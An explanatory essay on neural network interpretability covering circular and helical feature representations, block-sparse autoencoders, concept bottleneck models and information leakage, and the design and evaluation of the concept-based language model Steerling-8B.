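Two numbers that describe the same thing don't always make a two-dimensional feature, since they may be two separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions:

- **Separable.** The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
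- **Mixture.** On some inputs $b$ is zero and only $a$ varies, and these inputs don't overlap with the rest. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and a dog has only one breed.

A two-dimensional feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift makes its coordinates independent or puts a large share of its points on one line. When the seven days of the week lie on a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, however we turn the axes, so the coordinates are never independent. No straight line contains more than two of the days. Real activations are noisy, so researchers score how close a feature comes to meeting each condition, which makes irreducibility a matter of degree.

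Researchers looked for features that do not fit on a single axis by grouping the entries of sparse autoencoders by the angles between them, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and plotting the results. In GPT-2 small, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively for irreducibility out of 1,000. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third directions of variation, while the first measured intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

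Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. Such features may be rare, or they may have more dimensions than a two-dimensional plot can show.

### Moving a day around the circle

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

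For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear probe that maps activations onto the circle. They then moved one day's point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about the other day. Tests in Mistral with points inside and outside the circle suggest that the angle encodes the day. This is good evidence that the models compute with the plane, at least on these prompts.

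Points between the days on the circle are also meaningful. In Mistral, the vector for "very late on Tuesday" lies towards Wednesday, and the vector for "very early on Tuesday" lies towards Monday.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a richer example in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the activation vector for a number $a$ with a weighted sum of nine quantities, namely $a$ itself and the pair

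$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}$$

for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period, this shape is a helix, a circle that climbs as the number grows.

Some parts of this representation of numbers are easier to name than others. The linear part measures magnitude. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, but as with the circle for days of the week, the name applies to the whole plane and not to either axis. With period 2, the sine is zero for every whole number and the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the circle reduces to a single axis, which can be named parity. The same space can therefore contain both named axes and planes whose individual axes have no names.

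A model can add two numbers by adding their angles. In 27 + 35, the last digits, 7 and 5, are at 252 and 180 degrees. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72 degrees after a full turn. That is the angle for 2, the last digit of 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that GPT-J's attention heads move the two helices to the last token, where MLP layers build a helix for the sum.

Researchers tested how well a helix fits GPT-J's representation of numbers by running the model on a problem with the wrong first number, then inserting the fitted helix's vector for the right number. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real activation vector and 6.13 for the first nine PCA directions. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, however, the helix raised the score by only 5.16 points, while PCA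 raised it by 6.65, so the representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix misses.

### Why ordinary dictionaries break up a circle

A sparse autoencoder with one entry along each axis needs both entries to represent the point (0.71, 0.71) on a circle of radius 1, giving an activity penalty of 1.41λ. A third entry pointing at (0.71, 0.71) can represent the point alone, with a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favours extra entries around the circle, even though two are enough to describe every point exactly.

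*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves this for features spread evenly over a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, if the penalty is small enough. It also shows how quickly the number of entries can grow as the allowed error shrinks. If only one entry may be active at a time, rebuilding every point on the circle to within 0.1 takes 16 entries, each a line through the centre, and 0.01 takes 158. The number rises much faster with more dimensions.

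This is one explanation for feature splitting, and it suggests that the extra entries may be fragments of one feature. The proof covers autoencoders that penalise total activity. It doesn't show that training must break up features in autoencoders that instead limit the number of active entries.

### Learning blocks instead of directions

The remedy is to make the dictionary's entries *blocks*, small groups of directions that become active together. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, start from a model in which each activation is a sum of points from a few *concept manifolds*, curved shapes with few dimensions, such as the circle of days. Their ideal objective is to minimise

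$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_g z_g D_g\Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of blocks with } z_g \neq 0)$$

where $D_g$ holds the directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ holds the coordinates within it. The penalty counts each active block once, however many of its coordinates are nonzero. Searching every combination of blocks is impractical, so one version keeps the $k$ blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest, and another penalises the total length of these vectors. Every point on our circle has length 1, so under the second version they all cost λ and extra entries bring no benefit.

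The axes inside a block remain arbitrary. For any rotation $Q$,

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^\top)(Q D_g)$$

and the penalty is the same on both sides. Fel and colleagues accept this and treat the subspace as the unit of interpretation. To plot a block, they use PCA to choose axes after training.

On artificial data made of known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The test favours the blocks, because the data fit their assumptions exactly.

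Nobody knows the true shapes of the features in a real network, so the researchers compared *description lengths*, the number of bits needed to record an activation to a given accuracy. Some of these bits list which entries are active. If 32 of 16,384 separate directions are active, the list takes about 330 bits. If the same directions are grouped into 4,096 blocks of four and eight blocks are active, it takes about 81. The total also includes bits for the coordinates and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary.

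On DINOv3, a large vision model, blocks gave a shorter total description than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. The difference varied with these settings, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. The comparison held the number of active blocks fixed, so larger blocks also had more active coordinates, but the total includes the length needed to record them.

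### What the blocks contain

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun allowed each block up to 16 dimensions, but the average block effectively used about three. They suggest that this is unsurprising, since images show a three-dimensional world. One block responds to arches, and the position within it moves smoothly from the foot of an arch to its top.

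The clearest example of fragments joining up is in InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier researchers found neurons that each detect curves at particular angles, and sparse autoencoders later found features for some of the missing angles. A single block covers all of these angles. The block also contains a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees, which would explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and its upside-down version.

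Fel and colleagues checked a block against a known quantity by rendering twelve objects under a moving simulated sun. The length of one block's coordinate vector in DINOv3 followed the amount of sunlight on the object, whatever the object was. Another block followed the cast shadows.

They also changed blocks in SDXL, a model that generates images. Moving through its "pretzel" block produced pretzels with different twists and knots. Nearby points gave similar pretzels, but the axes of the grid laid over the block had no interpretable meaning.

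### Blocks in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are a poor match for language, where structure over time may matter more. Dalili and Mahdavi nevertheless got useful results from a similar method on GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They keep a fixed number of groups active and minimise

$$\text{average reconstruction error} + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k\rVert_*$$

where $E_k$ reads the coordinates of group $k$ from the activation and $D_k$ turns them back into a vector. The second term adds up how strongly each group responds along its independent directions, which discourages a group from using dimensions it doesn't need.

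In Mistral, one group held all twelve months in a ring. For GPT-2, they compared groups of six directions with three kinds of ordinary sparse autoencoder of the same total size:

| Test | Best ordinary autoencoder | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Absorption in families such as months or colours (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the member, such as which month | 68.9% | 86.2% |
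| Predicting activity from a written description | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The absorption test favours groups somewhat because it scores a whole group against individual entries. Groups still had much less absorption on a test that scored single coordinates for every method. The third test limited each method to six directions, so the higher score is more convincing evidence that a group keeps related values together. The last row shows that one description fits a group's activity less well, which is a drawback for anyone who wants names. For example, one GPT-2 group contains days, months, years and seasons in separate regions, so "day of the week" would be too narrow a name for it.

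The groups also affect the model's output. Removing the month group's subspace from Mistral's activations cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9% on prompts that called for one. Removing a random subspace made no difference.

An alternative is to divide the entire space into subspaces. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, learn a rotation $R$ and cut the rotated coordinates into consecutive blocks. They choose $R$ to minimise

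$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_s\sum_n \bigl(\text{distance from point } n \text{ to its nearest neighbour in subspace } s\bigr)$$

over $N$ activations. The idea is that points crowd together when a subspace contains a single variable. If size and danger are each either 0 or 1, the points fall at two places on each of the right axes but at three places on axes turned by 45 degrees. The method also merges subspaces that share too much information.

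Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces in one layer of GPT-2 small that represented the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. They tested these subspaces by changing one piece of information in a prompt and measuring how concentrated the effect was in one subspace, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to 1. Their subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of dictionary entries and 0.21 for a random rotation.

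These subspaces together make up the whole space, so naming them all would cover it coarsely. But the search starts from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, and some of the smaller ones it found have no clear interpretation.

Even a flat subspace may be the wrong shape for a concept. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) look for curved clusters of activations instead. Across nine language models, these clusters included a median of 45% of tokens, so this method also leaves much of the space undescribed.

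### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Even when every feature is a single direction, there may be more than one good set of names. For example, a model might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace, where each axis is an attribute, such as size, furriness or tail length, and each animal's vector is the sum of its attributes. People can name both the animal directions and the attribute directions, so we could describe the vector for an elephant as "elephant" or as a list of 50 attribute values.

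Here is the same situation with only two attributes, size and danger, measured relative to the average animal:

| Animal | Size | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Elephant | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Rabbit | −0.80 | −0.60 |

A tiger can be described by one animal entry, with a penalty of λ, or by two attribute entries, with a total penalty of 1.4λ, so a sparse autoencoder favours the animal description. Suppose one circuit in the model retrieves the fact that tigers have stripes, and another flags dangerous things. The stripes circuit reads the tiger direction, which takes one connection in the animal description but up to 50 in the attribute description of the full example. The danger circuit reads the danger axis, so it is simple in the attribute description. In the animal description it has three weights, 0.80, 0.28 and −0.60, and with 1,000 animals it would have 1,000.

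Putting both sets of directions in one dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because the "tiger" vector and the vectors for the tiger's attributes add up to twice the right vector. Halving every coefficient corrects the sum, but then no coefficient equals the value that a circuit uses, and every circuit seems to depend on both sets.

Even if "tiger" is just a frequent combination of attributes, the combination matters if a circuit reads it, because an account in terms of attributes alone would make that circuit hard to recognise. One could object that only the attributes are real features, since this model couldn't distinguish a tiger from another animal with exactly the same attributes. But we could also give each animal extra coordinates that identify it, and the alarm circuit would still read danger directly.

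The example shows that we can't tell from sparsity which description matches the computation. Researchers have to check the weights to see which directions the circuits read and write. Because the example is hypothetical, it doesn't show how often real models work this way.

### Interpretation without coordinates

If several sets of axes describe the same space equally well, perhaps interpretation shouldn't depend on axes at all. According to this proposal, a tool should reach the same conclusion whatever coordinates we use for a layer. Suppose $f$ computes the next layer's vector from the current one. We can re-describe the current layer with any smooth, reversible function $g$ and the next with another, $g'$, if we replace $f$ with

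$$g' \circ f \circ g^{-1}$$

which undoes the first change, applies the original computation and then makes the second change. The network still gives the same output for every input. The best argument for the proposal is that a finding which disappears under such a change may concern our bookkeeping and not the network.

Some findings hold under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. If a layer has 512 coordinates but the next layer depends only on a 22-dimensional summary of them, that remains true. The days also still lie on a loop, because such a change can stretch or bend a loop but can't cut it open. Straight lines, right angles and distances are not preserved. Neither is sparsity, because with this much freedom we can always find coordinates that make a layer's computation look sparse. The proposal therefore discards most of what makes a description easy to read.

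Some axes are special for reasons that don't depend on the observer. ReLU singles out the hidden units of an MLP layer, and Adam favours the native axes of the residual stream. The data can also favour a particular description. In images, for example, neighbouring pixels are related, and an arbitrary mixture of all the pixels would hide this.

A more practical rule is to ignore a difference between representations only if the architecture treats them the same way. Under this rule, individual hidden units of an MLP layer are still meaningful to study. In the residual stream, only directions and subspaces are meaningful, although training adds weak preferences for particular axes.

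### What a named subspace keeps

A named axis gives people a number that they can read, compare between inputs and change. A named subspace provides only some of this. The length of the vector inside the subspace can still measure how strongly a concept is present, as it does for sunlight in DINOv3. People can also change the concept if they know where in the subspace to move an input's representation, as when the researchers replaced one day with another.

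The name "day of the week" doesn't specify what increasing the first coordinate by 0.3 means. For the week, the angle solves this because it is a single number that follows the days in order, although its starting point is arbitrary and a single dot product can't compute it. The pretzel block has no such number yet, so its name identifies its subject but not what any movement inside it means.

Names also become less informative as subspaces grow. For example, "everything the model represents" is a correct but uninformative name for the whole space. If a 32-dimensional subspace is called "previous token", we know where to look for the previous token, but we still need examples or a probe to find out which token it was. A named subspace can therefore replace a named axis only when it is small and people can read positions inside it, as they can on the circle of days.

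## Training a model to compute with named concepts

When the parts of a network are named after training, the network may not compute with what the names describe. Another approach is to choose the names before training, label examples for them, and build the network to compute its answer only from the named scores. If this worked perfectly, existence, coverage and use would all hold by design, because every coordinate would have a name and the answer would depend on nothing else.

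### Concept bottlenecks and concept whitening

Two designs from 2020 set the pattern. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split an image classifier into two parts. A *concept encoder* $g$ turns a photograph of a bird into scores for labelled concepts, such as "black wings", and a *label predictor* $f$ computes the species from these scores alone. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_y\bigl(f(g(x)),\ y\bigr) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c\bigl(g(x),\ c\bigr)$$

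where $x$ is the photograph, $y$ is the correct species and $c$ is the list of correct concept labels. The first loss penalises wrong species and the second penalises wrong concepts. An engineer can minimise both together (*joint* training), train the encoder first and then the predictor on its scores (*sequential* training), or train the predictor on the correct labels instead of the scores (*independent* training).

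On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint version got about 20% wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, the bottleneck did slightly better than an ordinary network. People can also correct a wrong concept score, and the predictor will recompute the answer. Replacing just two scores with a radiologist's values cut the error on the X-rays by roughly a quarter.

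In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin kept the ordinary network and changed the axes of one layer. Their module first whitens the layer's vectors, as ICA does. It then looks for the rotation $Q$ whose axes $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ maximise

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} q_j \cdot \psi(x), \qquad Q^\top Q = I$$

where $\psi(x)$ is the whitened vector and $X_j$ is a set of $n_j$ example images of concept $j$. In other words, images of beds should score high on the "bed" axis. Training alternates between this step and ordinary classification. Without whitening, many of the layer's vectors could point in similar directions, and images of beds might score high on every axis.

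The module barely affected accuracy, and it let the researchers follow how concepts emerge from layer to layer. It produces true axes at right angles, but only listed concepts get one. The classifier can still use the other axes, so unlike a bottleneck, the module doesn't force the answer to depend on the named ones. Whitening also keeps the axes uncorrelated, which is a poor fit for concepts that tend to vary together, such as height and weight.

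### A wing colour score that carries the species

Suppose a concept bottleneck model must distinguish crows from male blackbirds using only the concept "black wings". Both species have black wings, so the correct label doesn't separate them. But the score can be any number between 0 and 1. If the encoder gives crows 0.9 and blackbirds 0.8, it correctly marks every bird as having black wings, and the predictor can still identify every crow by checking whether the score is above 0.85.

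This is *leakage*. A named score leaks if it carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat{C};\,Y) > I(C;\,Y)$$

where $C$ is the correct label, $\hat{C}$ is the score, $Y$ is the species and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In our example, the label reveals 0 bits about the species and the score reveals 1 bit. A score can also leak information about another concept, such as beak colour.

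Joint training rewards leakage because leakage can reduce the total loss. With the usual cross-entropy losses, weighted equally, lowering a blackbird's concept score from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.12 to the concept loss, but if the change lets the predictor tell blackbirds from crows, it cuts the species loss by up to 0.69 compared with guessing. Independent training removes this reward because the predictor isn't trained on the encoder's scores. Sequential training removes the encoder's reward too, but the encoder might still happen to give crows higher scores, and the predictor would learn to use the difference.

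Leakage can make a correct edit harmful. An expert who sees a score of 0.8 for "black wings" on a blackbird might raise it to 1, because the wings are definitely black, and the predictor will then answer "crow".

### Incomplete concept sets and residual channels

In this example, the bottleneck leaks because it lacks a concept that separates the two species. A concept set is *complete* if the input says almost nothing more about the answer once the concepts are known:

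$$I(Y;\,X \mid C) \approx 0$$

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, since labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. A classifier can't reliably recognise reptiles, for example, if nobody labelled scales. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottlenecks on bird photographs with fewer and fewer concepts, the versions that limit leakage lost more accuracy than the others.

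Researchers can use another model to produce more labels, but those labels may be wrong. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, made increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit. They then tested whether three vision-language models could identify the redder of two copies. The models often disagreed with one another and with the correct order. Two models' answers sometimes depended on which image was on the left. With one model's image encoder, matching each image to the nearest of a set of examples sorted by redness recovered the order perfectly, so the encoder did contain the right information.

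Another response to incompleteness is a *residual channel*, which passes unnamed information around the concepts. The predictor becomes $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\hat{c}$ holds the named scores and $\psi(x)$ holds any other information the network learns to use. This can restore accuracy, but the predictor may come to rely on the residual instead of the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of recognising apples from roundness and size, with texture in the residual. If texture is the easier clue, the network quickly learns the task through the residual, and the part that uses the concepts stops learning.

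### Fault or repair

Most earlier researchers treated leakage as a fault. They argued that it makes edits unpredictable, that it hides what the predictor is using, and that the leaked information may come from a *shortcut*, a clue that works only on the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is benign, and that when the concept set is incomplete, a model often needs leakage to be both accurate and responsive to corrections. For leakage to be benign, training must also minimise the error the model makes when people have supplied all the concepts.

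Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, show how leaked information can survive a correction. They represent each concept with a vector

$$\hat{c}_i = p_i\,v_i^{+}(x) + (1-p_i)\,v_i^{-}(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the concept is present, and the network computes both $v_i^{+}$ and $v_i^{-}$ from the image. Correcting "black wings" to "yes" sets $p_i$ to 1, which leaves $v_i^{+}(x)$. This vector can still carry the species, so the correction doesn't erase it.

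However, people usually correct only a few concepts, and a model can do well with none or all of them corrected but fail when only some are. For example, the model could have a second concept, "black tail", that also scores 0.9 for crows and 0.8 for blackbirds, and a residual that identifies the species. The predictor could add the two scores, use the residual if the sum is 2, and otherwise predict "crow" whenever the sum is above 1.7.

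| Concepts corrected to 1 | Sum for a crow | Sum for a blackbird | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.6 | 100% |
| One | 1.9 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |

After one correction, a blackbird has the same sum as an uncorrected crow. A training objective that covers only the first and last rows would not detect the problem. Concept embedding models guard against it by correcting concepts at random during training, so the predictor also learns from partly corrected inputs.

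I think Espinosa Zarlenga is right that removing leakage from an incomplete bottleneck can make it useless. I am less convinced by Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions when the concept set is incomplete. Such a model may predict badly, but it predicts only from the concepts, so they do explain its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new data differ from the training data. For someone who wants a score to measure the concept it is named after, leakage is a fault even when it improves accuracy.

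### How Guide Labs made 33,732 labels

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, takes this approach much further. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it. They first needed a list of concepts broad enough for general text, so they made a library called Atlas:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each chunk with its topics, purpose, tone and so on. This produced about 14 million different tags.
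2. They sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and dropped about 17,000 clusters that a language model rated as incoherent. A language model then named the remaining clusters and wrote a one-sentence description of each.
3. They repeatedly merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,606 content concepts. Fixed lists of tones, references to demographic groups and alignment-related categories brought the total to 33,732.
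4. They trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to new text and ran it on the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The library reflects the text it came from, and 38% of its concepts belong to science. The smaller model's concept labels were noisier than the original ones. A language model rated how present each assigned concept was in the text, from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The original assignments averaged 3.50 and the smaller model's averaged 2.94. The same language model had written the tags, although people who rated a small sample gave somewhat higher scores.

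To check whether the names make sense to people, the researchers ran a two-phase study. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest *lift*, which is a word's frequency in chunks with the concept divided by its overall frequency. Nine people saw only these lists, tried to name each concept and rated how recognisable it was. They rated the concept recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

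In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names people wrote in the first phase. Names of concepts with similar labels averaged 2.72, and names of nearby concepts in a library classification averaged 2.08.

This is decent evidence that a language model can name a cluster at least as well as a person working from a word list. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the language model had 50 to 100 tags from each cluster and the people had only the words. More importantly, the study evaluated only the labels in the library, so it doesn't show that Steerling-8B's score for "academic publishing" measures academic publishing.

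### The three parts of the vector

Steerling-8B writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in masked tokens within each block. At each position, its transformer layers produce a vector $h$ with 4,096 coordinates. An ordinary model would pass this vector straight to the output layer. In Steerling-8B, a *concept module* first splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

- The named part is $\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$, where $k_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 for Atlas concept $i$ and $K_i$ is the vector the model has learned for it.
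- The unnamed part is $\hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$, which has the same form but uses 101,196 "unknown concepts" that the model learns without labels.
- The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains after subtracting the other two.

In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a position. The score of each token $y$ is the dot product of $h$ with its output vector $W_y$, so it splits in the same way:

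$$\ell_y = \hat{k}\cdot W_y + \hat{u}\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

The first term is the sum of $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$ over the named concepts, so a user can see exactly how much "academic publishing" added to the score of the token "paperback" at the last step.

Training adds up four losses:

- The *language modelling loss* penalises wrong predictions of the masked tokens.
- The *concept loss* compares the scores with the Atlas labels. Because a label applies to a whole chunk, the loss uses the probability that the concept appears somewhere in it, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{i,t})$, over the masked positions $t$. Two positions with scores of 0.5 give 0.75.
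- The *reconstruction loss* trains $\hat{u}$ to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the correctly labelled concepts.
- The *independence loss* penalises correlations between the named and unnamed parts.

To make the model rely on the concepts, training randomly drops the residual. To limit leakage, it often replaces the predicted named scores with the correct labels. In a test on a smaller model, the concepts' vectors matched their names much less well when these replacements were reduced to zero during pretraining. Madsen and colleagues reduced them to zero in a later stage of training, because no correct labels are available when people use the model. The full model's concept vectors still matched their names, but none of the four interpretability measures tests whether an individual score leaks.

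### Cost and scale

Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model at many sizes, with and without the module, to measure how much it reduces performance. They conclude that the module shifts the scaling trends by a small, fixed amount. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

The experiments reportedly cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the comparison with and without the module covers a much smaller range. The largest models without it used about $10^{20}$ operations, while Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, or 760 times as many. Nobody trained a version of Steerling-8B without the module, so the penalty for using the module at that size is an extrapolation. A small penalty is plausible, since the module's share of the parameters falls from 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B.

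Comparisons with other models can't isolate the cost either, because those models differ in data, design and compute. These are average scores in percent:

| Model | Base model, seven tests | After instruction tuning, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
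| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

As a base model, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other models, which is respectable given that they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After it is trained to follow instructions, the gap widens to 26%. The other models are also fairly old, so the table is little help in judging how a model like this would compare with current ones.

The more surprising claim is that models become easier to interpret as they grow. In the small models, all four interpretability measures improved with compute. For one of them, *known concept alignment*, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well a concept's name matches the tokens its vector makes more likely. Steerling-8B scored 3.77, close to the predicted 3.87.

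The other trends are less certain. For the independence loss, where lower is better, a fit based on compute alone predicted 2.16 and a more detailed fit predicted 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, and it rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning.

The concept loss of 0.002 is almost uninformative because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk on held-out text. At that rate, a module that gave every concept the same tiny probability regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.0023.

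### How much the names explain

The split of each token's score is exact, but this doesn't show that the names are right. The residual is defined as whatever remains, so the three parts always add up to $h$. Our animal at (1, 2) could have a "named part" of (5, 5), an unnamed part of (0, 0) and a residual of (−4, −3), and the sum would still be exact. The split would also stay exact if we shuffled all 33,732 names. Any evidence that the named part is meaningful has to come from how training shaped it.

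*Concept contribution* is the researchers' measure of how much the concepts account for:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

Steerling-8B averages 0.876, but the numerator adds the named and unnamed parts together. The result is 0.875 whether the named part or the unnamed part contributes 6 to a token's score, if the other two parts contribute 1 each. In the second case, the named part is only an eighth of the total. Madsen and colleagues don't report the named share. The measure also uses absolute values, so a named contribution of 10 and an unnamed one of −9 count as 19, although together they change the score by only 1.

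Barbiero and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the named part. They measured the directions in which the vector before the output layer moves when earlier parts of the computation change slightly, and checked whether changes in the named scores span the same directions. About 500 of the named concepts were enough to span nearly all of these directions, which the researchers interpret as showing that predictions depend almost entirely on those concepts.

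I doubt this follows. The named scores are computed from $h$, and if $h$ effectively varies in only about 500 directions, almost any 500 different measurements of it would span those directions, whatever their names. The researchers' own check supports this doubt. When they kept only 16 concepts, their measure of the gap for the top $K$ concepts followed $\sqrt{1 - K/16}$ exactly, as it would for any $K$ independent directions in a 16-dimensional space. Repeating the test with 500 random measurements of $h$ would show whether the names matter.

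The residual contributes substantially to accuracy. When Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without one, concept contribution became 1 by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible of four endings to a passage, so guessing scores 0.25. Without the residual, the model therefore lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual in Steerling-8B.

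The module also sits only between the last transformer layer and the output layer. The 32 layers before it can compute $h$ in any way, so the concepts explain the last linear step but not how the model computes $h$. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't make the whole model understandable.

They say that the module sidesteps superposition because each concept has its own learned vector. But 33,732 named vectors in 4,096 dimensions must be linearly dependent, so the named concepts can't all be axes. With the unnamed concepts, there are 134,928 vectors, or about 33 per dimension. The named concepts are overlapping directions, though the overlaps could in principle be tiny, and Steerling-8B is closer to a very large supervised dictionary than to a space with named coordinates. As with POLAR's antonym pairs, many different lists of scores would produce the same named part.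 Training the scores on labels gives a reason to prefer one list, which POLAR's rule doesn't.

These overlaps cause side effects when a user tries to reduce a concept. Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" made publishing words less likely, but it also made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Madsen and colleagues therefore apply the subtraction only to tokens that adding the direction would make more likely.

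A concept is added by injecting its vector into the transformer's earlier layers. This was first tested on the pretrained model with 72 concepts. A language model rated how clearly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. Injection expressed the concept more strongly than describing it in the prompt (1.07 compared with 0.91), but the text read much worse (0.97 compared with 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. After further training that included practice with injected concepts, injection scored 1.25 for expressing the concept and 1.06 for how well the text read. The harmonic mean of these scores was 1.15, about the same as prompting had achieved on the pretrained model.

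### A residual that can't interfere

Barbiero and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, propose a different way to combine named concepts with a residual. The two positions fit together well because the design lets a model use unnamed information without having to encode it in the named scores.

Their first requirement is *isolation*. Training with the residual and then switching it off should leave exactly the concept-based model that training without it would have produced. In a simple version, the concept part $F(c)$ learns to predict the answer by itself, and the residual $r$ learns from the loss

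$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathrm{sg}[F(c)] + r,\ y\bigr)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, passes on the value of $F(c)$ but blocks the training signal from flowing back into it. The residual can therefore correct the concept part's mistakes without affecting what that part learns, so texture can't stop the apple recogniser from learning about roundness.

The second requirement is *consistency*, which concerns edits. If changing a concept from $c$ to $c'$ changes the concept part's score by some amount, it should change the full model's score by the same amount:

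$$f(c', z) - f(c, z) = F(c') - F(c)$$

where $z$ is the unedited input. Isolation alone doesn't ensure this. Suppose that setting "round" to 0 lowers the concept part's score for "apple" by 0.5. A residual that also reads the concepts could notice the change and add 0.5 back. The researchers build isolation into the architecture, but they only encourage consistency through the training loss.

They compared this design with several others in small language models trained on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A bottleneck with no residual had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the isolated residual did best. Switching the residual off made perplexity about as bad as in the plain bottleneck. The models therefore need much more than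 the named concepts to write even simple stories. This is another reason to want to know the named share for Steerling-8B.

They also edited concepts and measured the average effect on the next token. With an unconstrained residual, the effect was about a third of that in the plain bottleneck. With an isolated residual, it was roughly twice as large and stayed the same whether the residual was on or off, so consistency held well in this test.

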